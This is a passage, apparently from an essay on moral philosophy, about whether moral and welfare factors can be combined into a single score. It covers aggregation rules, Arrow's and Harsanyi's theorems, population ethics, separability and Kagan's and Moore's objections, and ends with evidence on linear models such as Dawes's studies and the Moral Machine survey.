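|---|---|---|---|
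| Utilitarian sum | 20 | 18 | A |
| Prioritarian sum, g = 0.5 | 12 | 12 | Tie |
| Nash product | 64 | 81 | B |
| Leximin | 4, then 16 | 9, then 9 | B |

Moving from A to B lowers Carol's welfare by 7 and raises Dan's by 5. People who agree on those figures, and on everything else about Carol and Dan, can still disagree about whether the move is an improvement. Choosing a formula for combining welfare means taking a side in that disagreement, so it is a moral choice.

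The prioritarian formula reduces most of the choice to one number, g. When g is 0, the formula is the utilitarian sum. As g approaches 1, its rankings approach those of the Nash product, and as g grows without limit, they approach those of leximin. A small gain to someone at welfare level 4 counts for twice as much as the same gain to someone at level 16 if g is 0.5, four times as much if g is 1, and sixteen times as much if g is 2. Some government guidance on costs and benefits uses weights of this kind. The formula is short for any value of g, but that value has to be chosen on other grounds.

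The rules also differ in what the welfare numbers have to mean. Each rule gives the wrong answer if it relies on a feature of the numbers that comes only from the choice of scale, like the choice between centimetres and inches.

| Rule | What the numbers must record | A rescaling that changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | How one person's gains compare with another's losses | Halve Carol's numbers: B wins, 13.5 to 12 |
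| Prioritarian sum, g = 0.5 | The same, and a meaningful zero | Add 10 to every number: A wins, 17.7 to 17.4 |
| Nash product | A meaningful zero for each person | Add 10 to every number: A wins, 364 to 361 |
| Leximin | Who is worse off than whom | Multiply Dan's numbers by five: A wins, because its lowest number is 16 and B's is 9 |

The Nash product doesn't require comparing Carol's welfare with Dan's, because halving Carol's numbers halves the product for both A and B, so their ranking doesn't change. But it works only when everyone's welfare is above zero, because two people at −4 have the same product, 16, as two people at 4. Leximin requires the least precise measurement of individual welfare, but it cannot be written as a single score when welfare varies continuously, for the same reason that Debreu's lexical ordering cannot.

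### Arrow's theorem and Sen's diagnosis

Kenneth Arrow believed that comparing one person's utility with another's is meaningless. In 1951 he asked how a society could rank its options using only each individual's ranking of them. He proved that with at least three options and two people, no rule can meet all five of his conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the conditions and discusses rules that satisfy all but one of them.

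| Condition | What it requires | A rule that fails only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings | Majority voting, used only where everyone's preferences fall along one left–right line |
| Ordering | The social ranking is complete and transitive | Majority voting on each pair of options |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers x to y, x ranks above y | A ranking fixed in advance, whatever people want |
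| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x and y | The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a person's ranking |
| Non-dictatorship | No one person's strict preferences always prevail | Adopting one person's ranking |

Independence is the least familiar condition. In the encyclopedia's example, fifteen people rank four options, and an option earns four points for each first place, three for each second, two for each third and one for each fourth. Option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. One person then moves x from second place to first and z from third to last. This reverses the social ranking, with x now beating z by 52 to 51, even though that person preferred x to z all along and nobody else changed their ranking.

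Amartya Sen traced the impossibility to the exclusion of interpersonal comparisons. In 1970 he showed that it remains even when we can measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another, as long as we cannot compare those strengths between people. In the example above, Carol prefers A and Dan prefers B, and without comparisons the case would look the same if Carol stood to lose 7,000 instead of 7. Any one of several kinds of comparison avoids the impossibility. If we can compare levels of welfare, leximin meets all of Arrow's conditions, and if we can compare gains and losses, the utilitarian sum does. Even a meaningful zero for each person is enough for a crude poverty measure that counts how many people fall below zero.

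Whether one person's welfare can be meaningfully compared with another's depends on what welfare is. Pleasure is hard to compare because each person experiences only their own. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, one could set everyone's most preferred outcome at the same level, but then a person who is content with cheap food and has it would count as just as well off as a person who is satisfied only by caviar and has it. Comparisons are easier if welfare is measured by people's resources or by what they are able to do. Arrow's result constrains elections severely because voters supply little more than rankings. An evaluation function for goodness is not limited to rankings, and most people already make rough comparisons of welfare when they judge that a starving child needs a meal more than they do.

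Comparing welfare between people allows more rules than one might want, but a few further conditions narrow the choice. In 1978 Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers considered rules that assume we can compare both levels and gains of welfare between people, but that the zero point has no meaning. They required a rule to treat people alike, to count a change as an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and to ignore people whom a choice does not affect. The rule also must not always side with the person who will be best off whichever option is chosen. Together with Arrow's requirements of universal domain, ordering and independence, these conditions leave only leximin and rules that agree with the utilitarian sum except perhaps when totals tie. The prioritarian sum is excluded because it needs a meaningful zero, so it remains available to anyone who thinks welfare has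 one.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Harsanyi's 1955 paper contains the strongest argument that a simple sum is exactly right. It concerns prospects, which are options that may lead to different outcomes with certain probabilities, and it rests on three premises:

1. What is good for each person satisfies expected utility theory.
2. What is good overall satisfies it too.
3. If a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the Pareto principle applied to prospects.

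Expected utility theory has four axioms. Completeness and transitivity are the conditions that Chang and Temkin have disputed. Independence (a different condition from Arrow's) requires that adding the same chance of a third prospect to two others never changes which of them is better. Continuity requires that if one prospect is better than a second, and the second better than a third, then some gamble between the best and the worst is better than the middle one, and another is worse. The axioms make it possible to measure utility with gambles. On a scale where Carol's worst outcome is 0 and her best is 1, an outcome has a utility of 0.6 if it is exactly as good for her as a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of the worst.

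*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives the sum from these premises with very little mathematics. In the version below, (0.6, 0.3) means an outcome with a utility of 0.6 for Carol and 0.3 for Dan, and V is the overall value of an outcome, with V(0, 0) set at 0.

1. Compare two coin tosses. The first leads to (0.6, 0.3) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The second leads to (0.6, 0) on heads and (0, 0.3) on tails. Carol has an even chance of 0.6 or 0 in both, and Dan has an even chance of 0.3 or 0 in both. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall.
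2. Overall value satisfies expected utility theory, so the value of a toss is the average of its two outcomes. Since the averages are equal, V(0.6, 0.3) = V(0.6, 0) + V(0, 0.3).
3. For Carol, 0.6 is exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of 1 and otherwise 0. If Dan stays at 0 throughout, the Pareto principle makes these equally good overall, so V(0.6, 0) = 0.6 × V(1, 0). In the same way, V(0, 0.3) = 0.3 × V(0, 1).
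4. The value of the outcome is therefore 0.6 times a weight for Carol plus 0.3 times a weight for Dan.

The same steps work for any utilities and any fixed number of people. The premises do not determine the weights, so Harsanyi's argument also needs a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Everyone's utility then depends on their welfare in the same way, and everyone has the same weight.

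The derivation also assumes that any outcome for Carol can occur together with any outcome for Dan. Harsanyi relied on this in 1955 without stating it, and later writers found proofs without this gap. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives one that uses no outside theorems. Philosophers now argue about the premises and what the conclusion means, but rarely about whether the conclusion follows.

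The conclusion also approximately holds under small departures from the Pareto principle. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, considers an evaluator who satisfies expected utility theory but sometimes scores an option below another that is no better for anyone. If the shortfall never exceeds some amount, the evaluator's scores are all within half that amount of a weighted sum. On a 100-point scale, for example, shortfalls of at most 4 points keep every score within 2 points of some weighted sum. This doesn't help a utilitarian whose opponents reject the Pareto principle in important cases, because the scores can then be far from a weighted sum.

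Completeness matters more to Harsanyi's result. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) belongs to a line of work on people whose rankings are incomplete, so that representing each person's ranking takes a set of utility functions. Representing overall goodness then takes a set too, and each function in it combines one utility function from each person's set. If Chang or Broome is right about careers, Harsanyi's premises support a family of sums, none of which is the single correct formula.

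### Objections to the premises

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying expected utility theory to overall goodness. Suppose Carol and Dan both need a kidney, only one is available, and their claims are equal. Giving it to Carol is as good as giving it to Dan. Independence then implies that tossing a coin for it is as good as giving it to Carol outright. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Dan a fair chance. If they are right, overall goodness violates Independence, and step 2 of the derivation fails.

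John Broome has replied that Diamond describes the outcomes too coarsely. "Carol gets the kidney after a fair toss" differs from "Carol gets the kidney and Dan never had a chance", and the second is worse if being treated unfairly is bad for Dan. Once the unfairness counts as part of Dan's welfare, the toss scores higher, and Diamond's case no longer counts against adding up welfare. But this makes the formula less simple, because a list of who ends up with a kidney is no longer enough to calculate the score. It also makes it harder to assume that any outcome for one person can be combined with any outcome for another, since Dan cannot lose a fair toss in an outcome where Carol received the kidney without one.

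Egalitarians have a reason to reject step 1 instead. Suppose one coin toss gives Carol and Dan 1 each on heads and 0 each on tails, while another gives Carol 1 and Dan 0 on heads and the reverse on tails. Each person's chances are the same in both, but the second toss is certain to leave one of them far better off than the other. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve are among those who accept the Pareto principle for certain outcomes and deny it for risky prospects. An awkward consequence of their position is that if the unequal toss gave the winner 1.01 instead of 1, someone who cares enough about equality would still have to choose the equal toss on Carol and Dan's behalf, even though the unequal one would be better for both.

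Unanimity can also mislead when people hold conflicting beliefs. Two men may both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his own chance of winning, though no single estimate would justify both preferences. Harsanyi's theorem avoids this case by assuming that everyone uses the same probabilities. Sen found a different problem, a conflict between the Pareto principle and individual rights. In his example, two men called Lewd and Prude disagree about a scandalous novel. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then to read it himself, then for nobody to read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd do so. If each man may decide about his own reading, Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it, and nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto principle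 makes the ranking circular. The case has much less force against a formula that takes welfare as its input, because Prude may dislike what Lewd reads without being any worse off.

### What the utilities measure

Sen objected in the 1970s that the theorem does not establish utilitarianism even if all its premises are true, and John Weymark later developed the objection. The theorem shows that goodness is a sum of utilities derived from comparing gambles, whereas utilitarians claim it is a sum of welfare.

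The gap affects how outcomes A and B compare for Carol and Dan. If the utility of a life is the square root of its welfare, A has a total utility of 4 + 2 = 6 and B has 3 + 3 = 6, so they tie, as they do under the prioritarian sum with g = 0.5. Harsanyi's conclusion is therefore compatible with prioritarianism at any value of g. With g = 1, it also allows the Nash product's ranking of outcomes that involve no risk, since comparing products is the same as comparing sums of logarithms. It excludes only leximin among the four rules, because expected utility theory requires a single numerical score.

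As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, the theorem still links a question about risk to one about inequality. If utility is the square root of welfare, an even chance of 16 or 4 is worth (4 + 2)/2 = 3 to Carol, the same as 9 for certain. Outcome A contains the same welfare levels of 16 and 4, and outcome B gives everyone 9. Given Harsanyi's premises and impartiality, anyone who thinks a certain 9 is as good for Carol as the gamble must therefore hold that B is as good as A, while anyone who ranks the gamble by its average of 10 must prefer A. Harsanyi had illustrated this connection in 1953 by imagining an observer with an equal chance of being any member of society, for whom outcome A is a gamble between 16 and 4.

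A utilitarian can therefore complete the argument by showing that only average welfare matters in gambles. Broome calls this claim Bernoulli's Hypothesis and admits that it looks implausible. It implies that an even chance of doubling one's welfare or losing all of it is as good as keeping one's current welfare, and that a tiny bonus would make the gamble better. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. Impartiality and the other premises imply that one attitude to risk is correct for everyone. It would be odd if that attitude were some particular degree of caution, whereas risk neutrality at least stands out from the alternatives. This is a reason to prefer neutrality to, say, g = 0.37, but it does little to make the double-or-nothing gamble look sensible.

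In another reply, Broome and Hilary Greaves deny that there is an independent amount of welfare for utility to match. Saying that one box is "twice the size" of another could mean twice the height, twice the area of a face or twice the volume, and statements about how much better one life is than another may be just as indeterminate. If so, people may define amounts of welfare by gambles, and the sum of utilities is then the sum of welfare. Other definitions are possible, each with its own assumptions. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health, but this treats lifetime welfare as a sum over time and excludes diminishing returns to a longer life. Anyone who adopts one of these other measures can still be a prioritarian. On this reply, the utilitarian formula is correct partly because of how its defenders choose to measure welfare.

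Mongin (1994) concluded that at least one of Sen's major objections could be answered, although several questions of interpretation remained open. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) defended the theorem's relevance by starting with a utilitarian ranking of certain outcomes and assuming that it extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The theorem's sum is then a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. This answers the objection that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, but a prioritarian would not accept the initial ranking. Harsanyi's premises give good reason to think that goodness is additive across people, but much weaker reason to think that the quantities to add are amounts of welfare.

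### When the number of people changes

Harsanyi's theorem covers a fixed group of people, but many choices affect how many people will exist. Three short formulas extend the sum to such choices. One uses total welfare and another the average. The third, critical-level utilitarianism, subtracts a fixed amount *c* from each person's welfare before adding, so an extra life improves the outcome only if its welfare is above *c*.

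Each formula has a well-known drawback. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto, 2025) illustrates two of these drawbacks with a population of ten people at welfare level 10. Level 1 is a life of bare survival in poverty, and a life below 0 is not worth living. The last row of the table adds critical-level utilitarianism with *c* = 2.

| Formula | Ten people at 10 | 101 people at 1 | Ten at 10 plus 100 at 1 | Ten at 10 plus one at −1 |
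|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 101 | 200 | 99 |
| Average | 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Critical level, *c* = 2 | 80 | −101 | −20 | 77 |

Judged by total welfare, a population of 101 people whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a population of ten who live well. However good the lives in the smaller population are, enough barely worthwhile lives will have a greater total. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

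Average welfare avoids it, but ranks the last column above the second-to-last. This means that adding one person whose life is not worth living is better than adding 100 people whose lives are worth living. Gustaf Arrhenius named this the Sadistic Conclusion. Average welfare also ranks one person at 101 above a million people at 100.

Critical-level utilitarianism ranks the 101 poor lives far below the ten good ones, but it also implies the Sadistic Conclusion, since 77 is greater than −20. It permits a milder version of the Repugnant Conclusion just above the critical level, where 801 people at 2.1 score 80.1 and rank above the ten people at 10. Raising *c* makes the lives just above it better, but then more lives worth living count as making the world worse. Someone has to decide which quality of life *c* represents, because a scale of welfare does not determine it.

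More ingenious formulas run into similar trouble. Arrhenius proved in 2000 that no ranking of populations by welfare can meet all six of the following conditions:

- It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.
- It avoids the Sadistic Conclusion.
- It never ranks a perfectly equal population below an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.
- If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
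- If adding some people who are worse off than the existing population makes things worse, adding more people who are worse off still is at least as bad.
- For some number *n*, adding *n* people with very high welfare and one person slightly below zero is at least as good as adding *n* + 1 people with very low positive welfare.

Sakamoto proves a related theorem with a shorter argument. His conditions rule out both conclusions. They also require that spreading the same total welfare equally never makes things worse, that raising everyone's welfare in an equal population makes things better, and that arbitrarily small changes in welfare do not cause jumps in the ranking. Finally, adding one person at level 0 to a population with lives worth living must not make things worse if the others gain enough.

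The ten people at 10 show how these conditions conflict. Suppose that raising them to 20 would be enough to make up for adding one person at 0. To avoid the Sadistic Conclusion, adding people barely above 0 must never be worse than adding people barely below it, whatever the numbers. Letting both levels shrink towards 0 implies that adding one person at 0 is exactly as good as adding 1,990. So ten people at 20 and 1,990 at 0 are at least as good as the original ten. Sharing the total of 200 equally gives 2,000 people at 0.1, which is no worse, and 2,000 people at 0.11 are better still, so they are better than the original ten. Adding more people at 0 before sharing gives the same result for any positive level, however low, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. The argument does not require that every pair of populations can be ranked, so allowing gaps in the ranking does not avoid this conclusion.

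Dropping the condition about compensation avoids it. Sakamoto constructs a two-term formula that meets all the other conditions. One term rises with total welfare but never passes a ceiling. The other is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* people's welfare, and it falls to zero if anyone is at 0 or below. In a simple version with a ceiling of 1, ten people with welfare of 10 each score 100/101 + 10, or about 11. Adding one person at 0 lowers the score to below 1, and it stays there even if the other ten rise to a million each. Sakamoto does not regard this as an acceptable solution.

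Another response is to stop treating the Repugnant Conclusion as a reason to reject a theory. In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and demographers published a joint statement in the journal *Utilitas* arguing that a theory of population ethics can be adequate without avoiding it. Spears (2021), one of the signatories, reported that their reasons differed: some think the conclusion is true, some are unsure but think its truth would matter little, and others think it makes no sense. Critics on the forum where he posted his summary objected that the statement appealed to the signatories' standing and offered little new argument, and that nobody had surveyed the field to see how many specialists disagreed. Spears replied that the statement took a substantive position and that joint statements are common in other disciplines. The signatories did not endorse total utilitarianism, and their agreement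 is weak evidence for it. But if they are right, the best-known objection to the shortest of the three formulas is no longer decisive.

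## Whether moral factors can be added together

The rules for combining welfare depend only on how well people's lives go. Many people think other things matter too, such as promises, debts of gratitude and what people deserve. A weighted sum could include them all, as Shannon's formula includes both pawns and mobility.

The best-known list of such factors comes from W. D. Ross, who described several "prima facie duties" in 1930. A prima facie duty is a consideration that settles what to do if nothing else is at stake, and that other duties can outweigh. Ross listed keeping one's word (fidelity), making up for wrongs one has done (reparation), returning favours (gratitude), matching happiness to merit (justice), helping others (beneficence), improving oneself, and not harming others (non-maleficence). With a weight for each, the list becomes an evaluation function:

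Eval(act) = (w₁ × fidelity) + (w₂ × reparation) + (w₃ × gratitude) + … + (w₇ × non-maleficence)

Suppose a driver who has promised to meet a friend passes an accident. If breaking the promise counts for −3 and helping the injured counts for +8, she should stop, but if stopping would only save a stranger ten minutes, worth +1, she should drive on.

Ross accepted part of this view, holding that the right act has the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. But he denied that any general rule fixes how much each duty weighs, and left that to judgement in each case. The formula requires a stronger assumption, that each duty has the same weight in every situation.

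### When a ranking can be written as a sum

People can judge which of two options is better, but they can't observe the numbers in such a sum, so the claim has to be tested using only rankings. Debreu supplied a test in 1960, and the economist W. M. Gorman simplified it in 1968. Their condition, usually called separability or independence, requires that if two options are the same on some factors, the levels of those factors never affect which option is better.

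In symbols, take any group of factors. Let *a* and *b* be two ways of filling in that group, and let *c* and *d* be two ways of filling in all the rest. Write ≽ for "is at least as good as". The group is separable if, for every *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*,

(a, c) ≽ (b, c) if and only if (a, d) ≽ (b, d).

Suppose that every group is separable, that at least three factors make a difference, and that the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, with factors that vary continuously. Then there is a function for each factor such that options with a higher total rank higher:

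u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

Gorman showed that one need not check every group, because if two overlapping groups are separable, so are their union and their overlap. With Ross's seven duties in a row, it is enough to check the six neighbouring pairs instead of all 126 groups. (Where factors take only a few values, such as yes and no, a sum still requires separability, but separability no longer guarantees a sum.)

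For the driver, separability means that if stopping is better than keeping the promise when neither act would repay a favour, it is also better when both would. Separability does not require the functions to be straight lines, so a tenth broken promise can count for less than the first. It also allows some formulas that do not look like sums, such as the Nash product, which ranks outcomes in the same order as a sum of logarithms. For the same reason, the Human Development Index remained separable when it changed from a sum to a product.

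Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, prove a similar theorem for people whose choices are partly random. They assume that if one knows how changing each of two factors separately affects the chance that a person picks an option, one can work out the effect of changing both together. Given three further axioms, that chance depends only on the difference between two sums, one for each option.

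### A factor that matters in one case and not in another

Moral philosophers often assume separability without saying so. In 1975 James Rachels compared two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One drowns his cousin, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by until he is dead. Neither man seems to have acted worse. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself, and so cannot make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

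In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objected that arguments of this kind assume that moral factors add up. The assumption is easy to deny. Suppose that when someone dies, the agent's conduct scores −10 if the agent killed the victim or wanted the victim dead, and −1 otherwise.

| Agent's attitude | Agent kills | Agent lets die | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the victim dead | −10 | −10 | 0 |
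| Does not want the victim dead | −10 | −1 | 9 |

The top row contains the two cousins. The bottom row could contain a careless driver who kills a pedestrian and a person who fails to give money that would have saved a stranger. This rule agrees with Rachels about the cousins and with common opinion about the driver, and it can be stated in one sentence. But no sum can reproduce it, because killing and letting die tie in the top row but not in the bottom row. This violates separability, and rescaling the numbers cannot remove a tie. The objection applies equally to Rachels's opponents, who cannot infer from the driver's case that killing is always worse than letting die.

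Someone who thinks moral factors can be added together could say that killing does make the first man's act worse, but people fail to notice because both acts are so vile. But if people's judgements about the cousins are that unreliable, Rachels could not rely on them either.

Equality, one of the terms in Bostrom's policy formula, may also matter only in some comparisons. Dancy's *Essentially Comparative Concepts* discusses Parfit's claim that inequality does not make an outcome worse when it comes about by "mere addition", adding people whose lives are worth living without affecting anyone else. Adding 100 people at welfare level 1 to ten people at level 10 produces a very unequal population. On one reading of Parfit, the inequality is no objection to this change, but would be an objection to reaching the same distribution by making 100 people worse off. A formula that gives equality a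 fixed weight would penalise both changes.

### Pleasure in another's suffering

G. E. Moore warned in 1903 that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. A standard example is the pleasure someone takes in watching another person suffer. In the table below, the pleasure in the right-hand column is pleasure at the suffering.

| | Nobody suffers | Someone suffers |
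|---|---|---|
| The onlooker feels no pleasure | 0 | −10 |
| The onlooker feels pleasure | +5 | −15 |

Adding +5 for the pleasure to −10 for the suffering would give −5, so the onlooker's enjoyment would improve the situation. Many people share Moore's view that it makes things worse. If they are right, the same amount of pleasure counts for +5 in one column and −5 in the other. A fixed weight for pleasure would then have the wrong sign in some cases, whereas in the cousins' case a factor only lost its importance.

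Hedonists, who hold that pleasure is the only good, reply that the onlooker's pleasure in the suffering is itself good, and that people condemn it because cruel people tend to cause suffering. One can remove that tendency from the example by supposing that an accident caused the suffering and that the onlooker will never harm anyone. A consistent hedonist will say that the enjoyment then makes things better, but anyone who still thinks it makes things worse has a reason to reject the sum.

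One can also keep the sum and change the list of factors. If "innocent pleasure" counts for +5 and "malicious pleasure" for −5, the bottom right-hand cell is −10 − 5 = −15, as Moore would want. Brown argues in *The Significance of Value Additivity* (2020) that something like this is almost always possible. His main example is a view inspired by Kant, on which it is better for virtuous people to be happy and for vicious people to be unhappy. This seems incompatible with addition, because happiness would have to add value in one case and subtract it in the other.

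Brown traces the conflict to a careless definition of addition, under which the value of "X and Y" is always the value of X plus the value of Y. If Y is the same as X, this makes the value of X twice itself, so everything has a value of zero. To avoid counting the same thing twice, Brown allows only parts that do not overlap. Being virtuous and happy then has three basic parts, each of which rules out one of the other combinations. The values in the middle column are illustrative, and the right-hand column follows from them.

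| Combination | Its value | Value of ruling it out |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 10 | −8 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 2 | 0 |
| Vicious and happy | −6 | 8 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 0 | 2 |

The value of each combination is the sum of the values of ruling out the other three. For a virtuous, happy person this is 0 + 8 + 2 = 10, and for a vicious, happy person it is −8 + 0 + 2 = −6. The method would work for almost any values in the middle column.

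Brown concludes that whether value is additive hardly matters for propositions like these, though it can matter for things whose parts exist separately, such as a bicycle and its pedals. His argument removes the logical conflict between organic unities and addition, but it does not provide a compact formula, because the right-hand column needs as many numbers as there are combinations. A compact formula would have to add up a short list of factors, and the examples from Kagan and Moore suggest that no such list is exactly right without extra terms.

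### What interactions cost

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. The table shows how many numbers someone would have to supply to score every combination of yes-or-no factors.

| What the formula allows | Ten factors | Thirty factors |
|---|---|---|
| A weight for each factor | 10 | 30 |
| The same, plus a term for each pair | 55 | 465 |
| The same, plus a term for each group of three | 175 | 4,525 |
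| Any interaction at all | 1,024 | 1,073,741,824 |

Allowing each pair of ten factors to interact adds 45 terms to the original ten weights, which is still manageable. If any combination of factors may interact, the formula becomes a list of verdicts, one for each combination. A person who judged one combination a minute would finish the list for ten factors in about 17 hours and the list for thirty in about 2,000 years. But these are upper limits. The rule about killing and wanting someone dead needs only one interaction term, and a formula with ten weights and three or four interactions would still be compact.

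Chess programmers have met the same problem. UC Irvine's *Evaluation Functions* (1997), a set of lecture notes, describes a fast method that uses a table to value each piece by its square, then adds the values. A pawn just in front of a castled king might be worth 1.2, and a pawn two rows further forward only 1. If the king then moves away, the pawns keep their bonus even though they no longer protect it, because the table cannot represent an interaction between two moving pieces. Some programs rebuilt the table partway through the search. According to the notes, the reason for using sums is that they are simple and work "ok in practice".

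Interactions can also make it harder to choose, even when all the values are known. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this with a salad bar where a customer rates each of 30 ingredients from −10 to +10. If the ratings simply add up, the best salad contains every ingredient with a positive rating, and the customer needs to check each ingredient only once. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each rate above 9 and taste disgusting together. If any combination can taste better or worse than its ingredients' ratings suggest, the customer has to consider all 1,073,741,823 possible salads. That would take about 34 years at one salad a second, and each further ingredient would double the time.

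A government choosing a package from 30 possible reforms faces the same difficulty if the effects of each reform depend on the others. The difficulty does not arise for someone choosing between two acts, because they have to score only two options, however many factors interact within each.

### Inaccurate sums that predict well

A sum can leave out every interaction between factors and still put most options in nearly the right order. The classic evidence comes from *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, in which the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) compared people's predictions with weighted sums of the same information. A proper linear model uses the weights that best fit the data, while an improper one uses weights chosen in some other way, such as equal or random weights.

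One of his examples has only two terms, the rate at which a couple make love minus the rate at which they argue. The score was positive for 28 of 30 happily married couples and negative for all 12 unhappy couples. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, adds that researchers should ask about happiness before the counting begins, because one woman looked at her totals and decided to divorce.

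Dawes's main evidence was five comparisons. The figures are correlations with the true result, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

| What people predicted | Average judge | Sum fitted to the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
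| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by Oregon faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

In the first comparison, 29 clinical psychologists judged 861 patients from 11 scores on a personality test. The next two used ten measures of each of 90 graduate students to predict their first-year grades. The fourth used test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the college to predict how faculty would later rate 111 students, although the figure for the admissions committee covers only 23 of them. Equal weights did better than the average judge in all four comparisons, and better than fitted weights on new cases in three of them. Even random weights did at least as well as the judges,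 as long as each had the right sign. The sums were still not very accurate predictors, since no correlation in the first four rows exceeds 0.69.

The ellipse experiment is the closest parallel to moral factors that interact. The experimenters gave each ellipse a value based on its size (*i*), eccentricity (*j*) and greyness (*k*), using the formula ij + jk + ik. Every term in the formula is an interaction between two of the measurements. An ellipse with measurements of 2, 2 and 2 has a value of 12, and one with 1, 1 and 4 has a value of 9, though an equal-weight sum gives 6 for both. Yet the equal-weight sum had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. The participants' judgments had an average correlation of 0.84, even though they were told the right answer after every trial.

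Dawes was clear that such results require someone to choose the right factors and put them on a common scale. Each factor must also be "conditionally monotone", meaning that more of it predicts a higher value whatever the levels of the others. The ellipses meet this condition, because increasing any measurement increases the value as long as the others are positive. Factors like those in Kagan's argument nearly meet it too, since killing sometimes makes no difference but never makes an act better. Moore's example does not, because pleasure at suffering makes things worse. If malicious pleasure is rare, a sum that gives pleasure a positive weight could still be right most of the time, but it would always be wrong about the sadist.

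Another condition is that the factors must not be negatively correlated. If X and Y are uncorrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, so it makes little difference which one a person uses. If the correlation between X and Y is −0.5, the two sums have a correlation of only 0.50, and at −0.8 they are uncorrelated. This limits what Dawes's results can show about moral dilemmas. People don't need a formula when one option is better in every respect. In the remaining choices, the weights matter most because an option that does better on one factor tends to do worse on another.

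In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups opposed it. Policymakers told the researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman that three effects mattered: stopping an attacker from firing back, the risk of serious injury, and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight these effects, so the researchers weighted them equally and found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure people. The city adopted it. Any positive weights would have favoured that bullet over the old one, because it was better in every respect. But there were eight bullets that no other bullet beat on both effectiveness and harm. The choice among them depended on the weights, and ballistics tests could not show that equal weights were right.

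### Sums fitted to moral judgements

Since no record of true goodness exists, researchers have tested sums of moral factors against people's moral judgements. These tests measure how well a formula matches those judgements, which may be wrong.

The largest source of data is the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked people whom a driverless car should kill when it cannot spare everyone. It collected about 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries. The groups at risk were drawn from twenty kinds of character, including girls, doctors, criminals and dogs. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) uses 15.2 million of these decisions, all in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. It fits several formulas to 80 per cent of the data and tests them on the rest.

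| Method | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| A weight for each kind of character | 71.9% |
| Both of these added together | 75.6% |
| The same, with extra contrasts and interactions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Looking up how people answered each dilemma | 80.4% |

The combined sum had 22 weights, while the neural network had over 3,000 adjustable numbers and could represent any kind of interaction between factors. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the sum achieved more than nine tenths of the network's improvement over guessing. Even the network scored well below 100 per cent, because people gave different answers to the same dilemma.

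The formula made large errors in some types of case that don't show in the average. In one type, the car was heading for a person crossing illegally and could save them only by swerving into an animal crossing legally. The formula added the penalty for swerving to the penalty for crossing illegally, and the total outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. In one such dilemma, it predicted that 70 per cent of people would let the car kill the human, but only 30 per cent did.

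Agrawal and colleagues also found a direct violation of separability. Suppose people must choose between saving a girl and saving an old woman, and then an adult woman is added to each side. A sum would give the same verdict as before, because both sides gain the same amount. The survey answers fitted this when the girl's side was crossing legally. When it was crossing illegally, people were less willing to save that side once the adult was added, perhaps because they excused a child for breaking the law but not an adult. In a new experiment designed to check this, three of the four predicted differences appeared, and there was no significant difference in seven of the eight cases where the researchers had predicted none.

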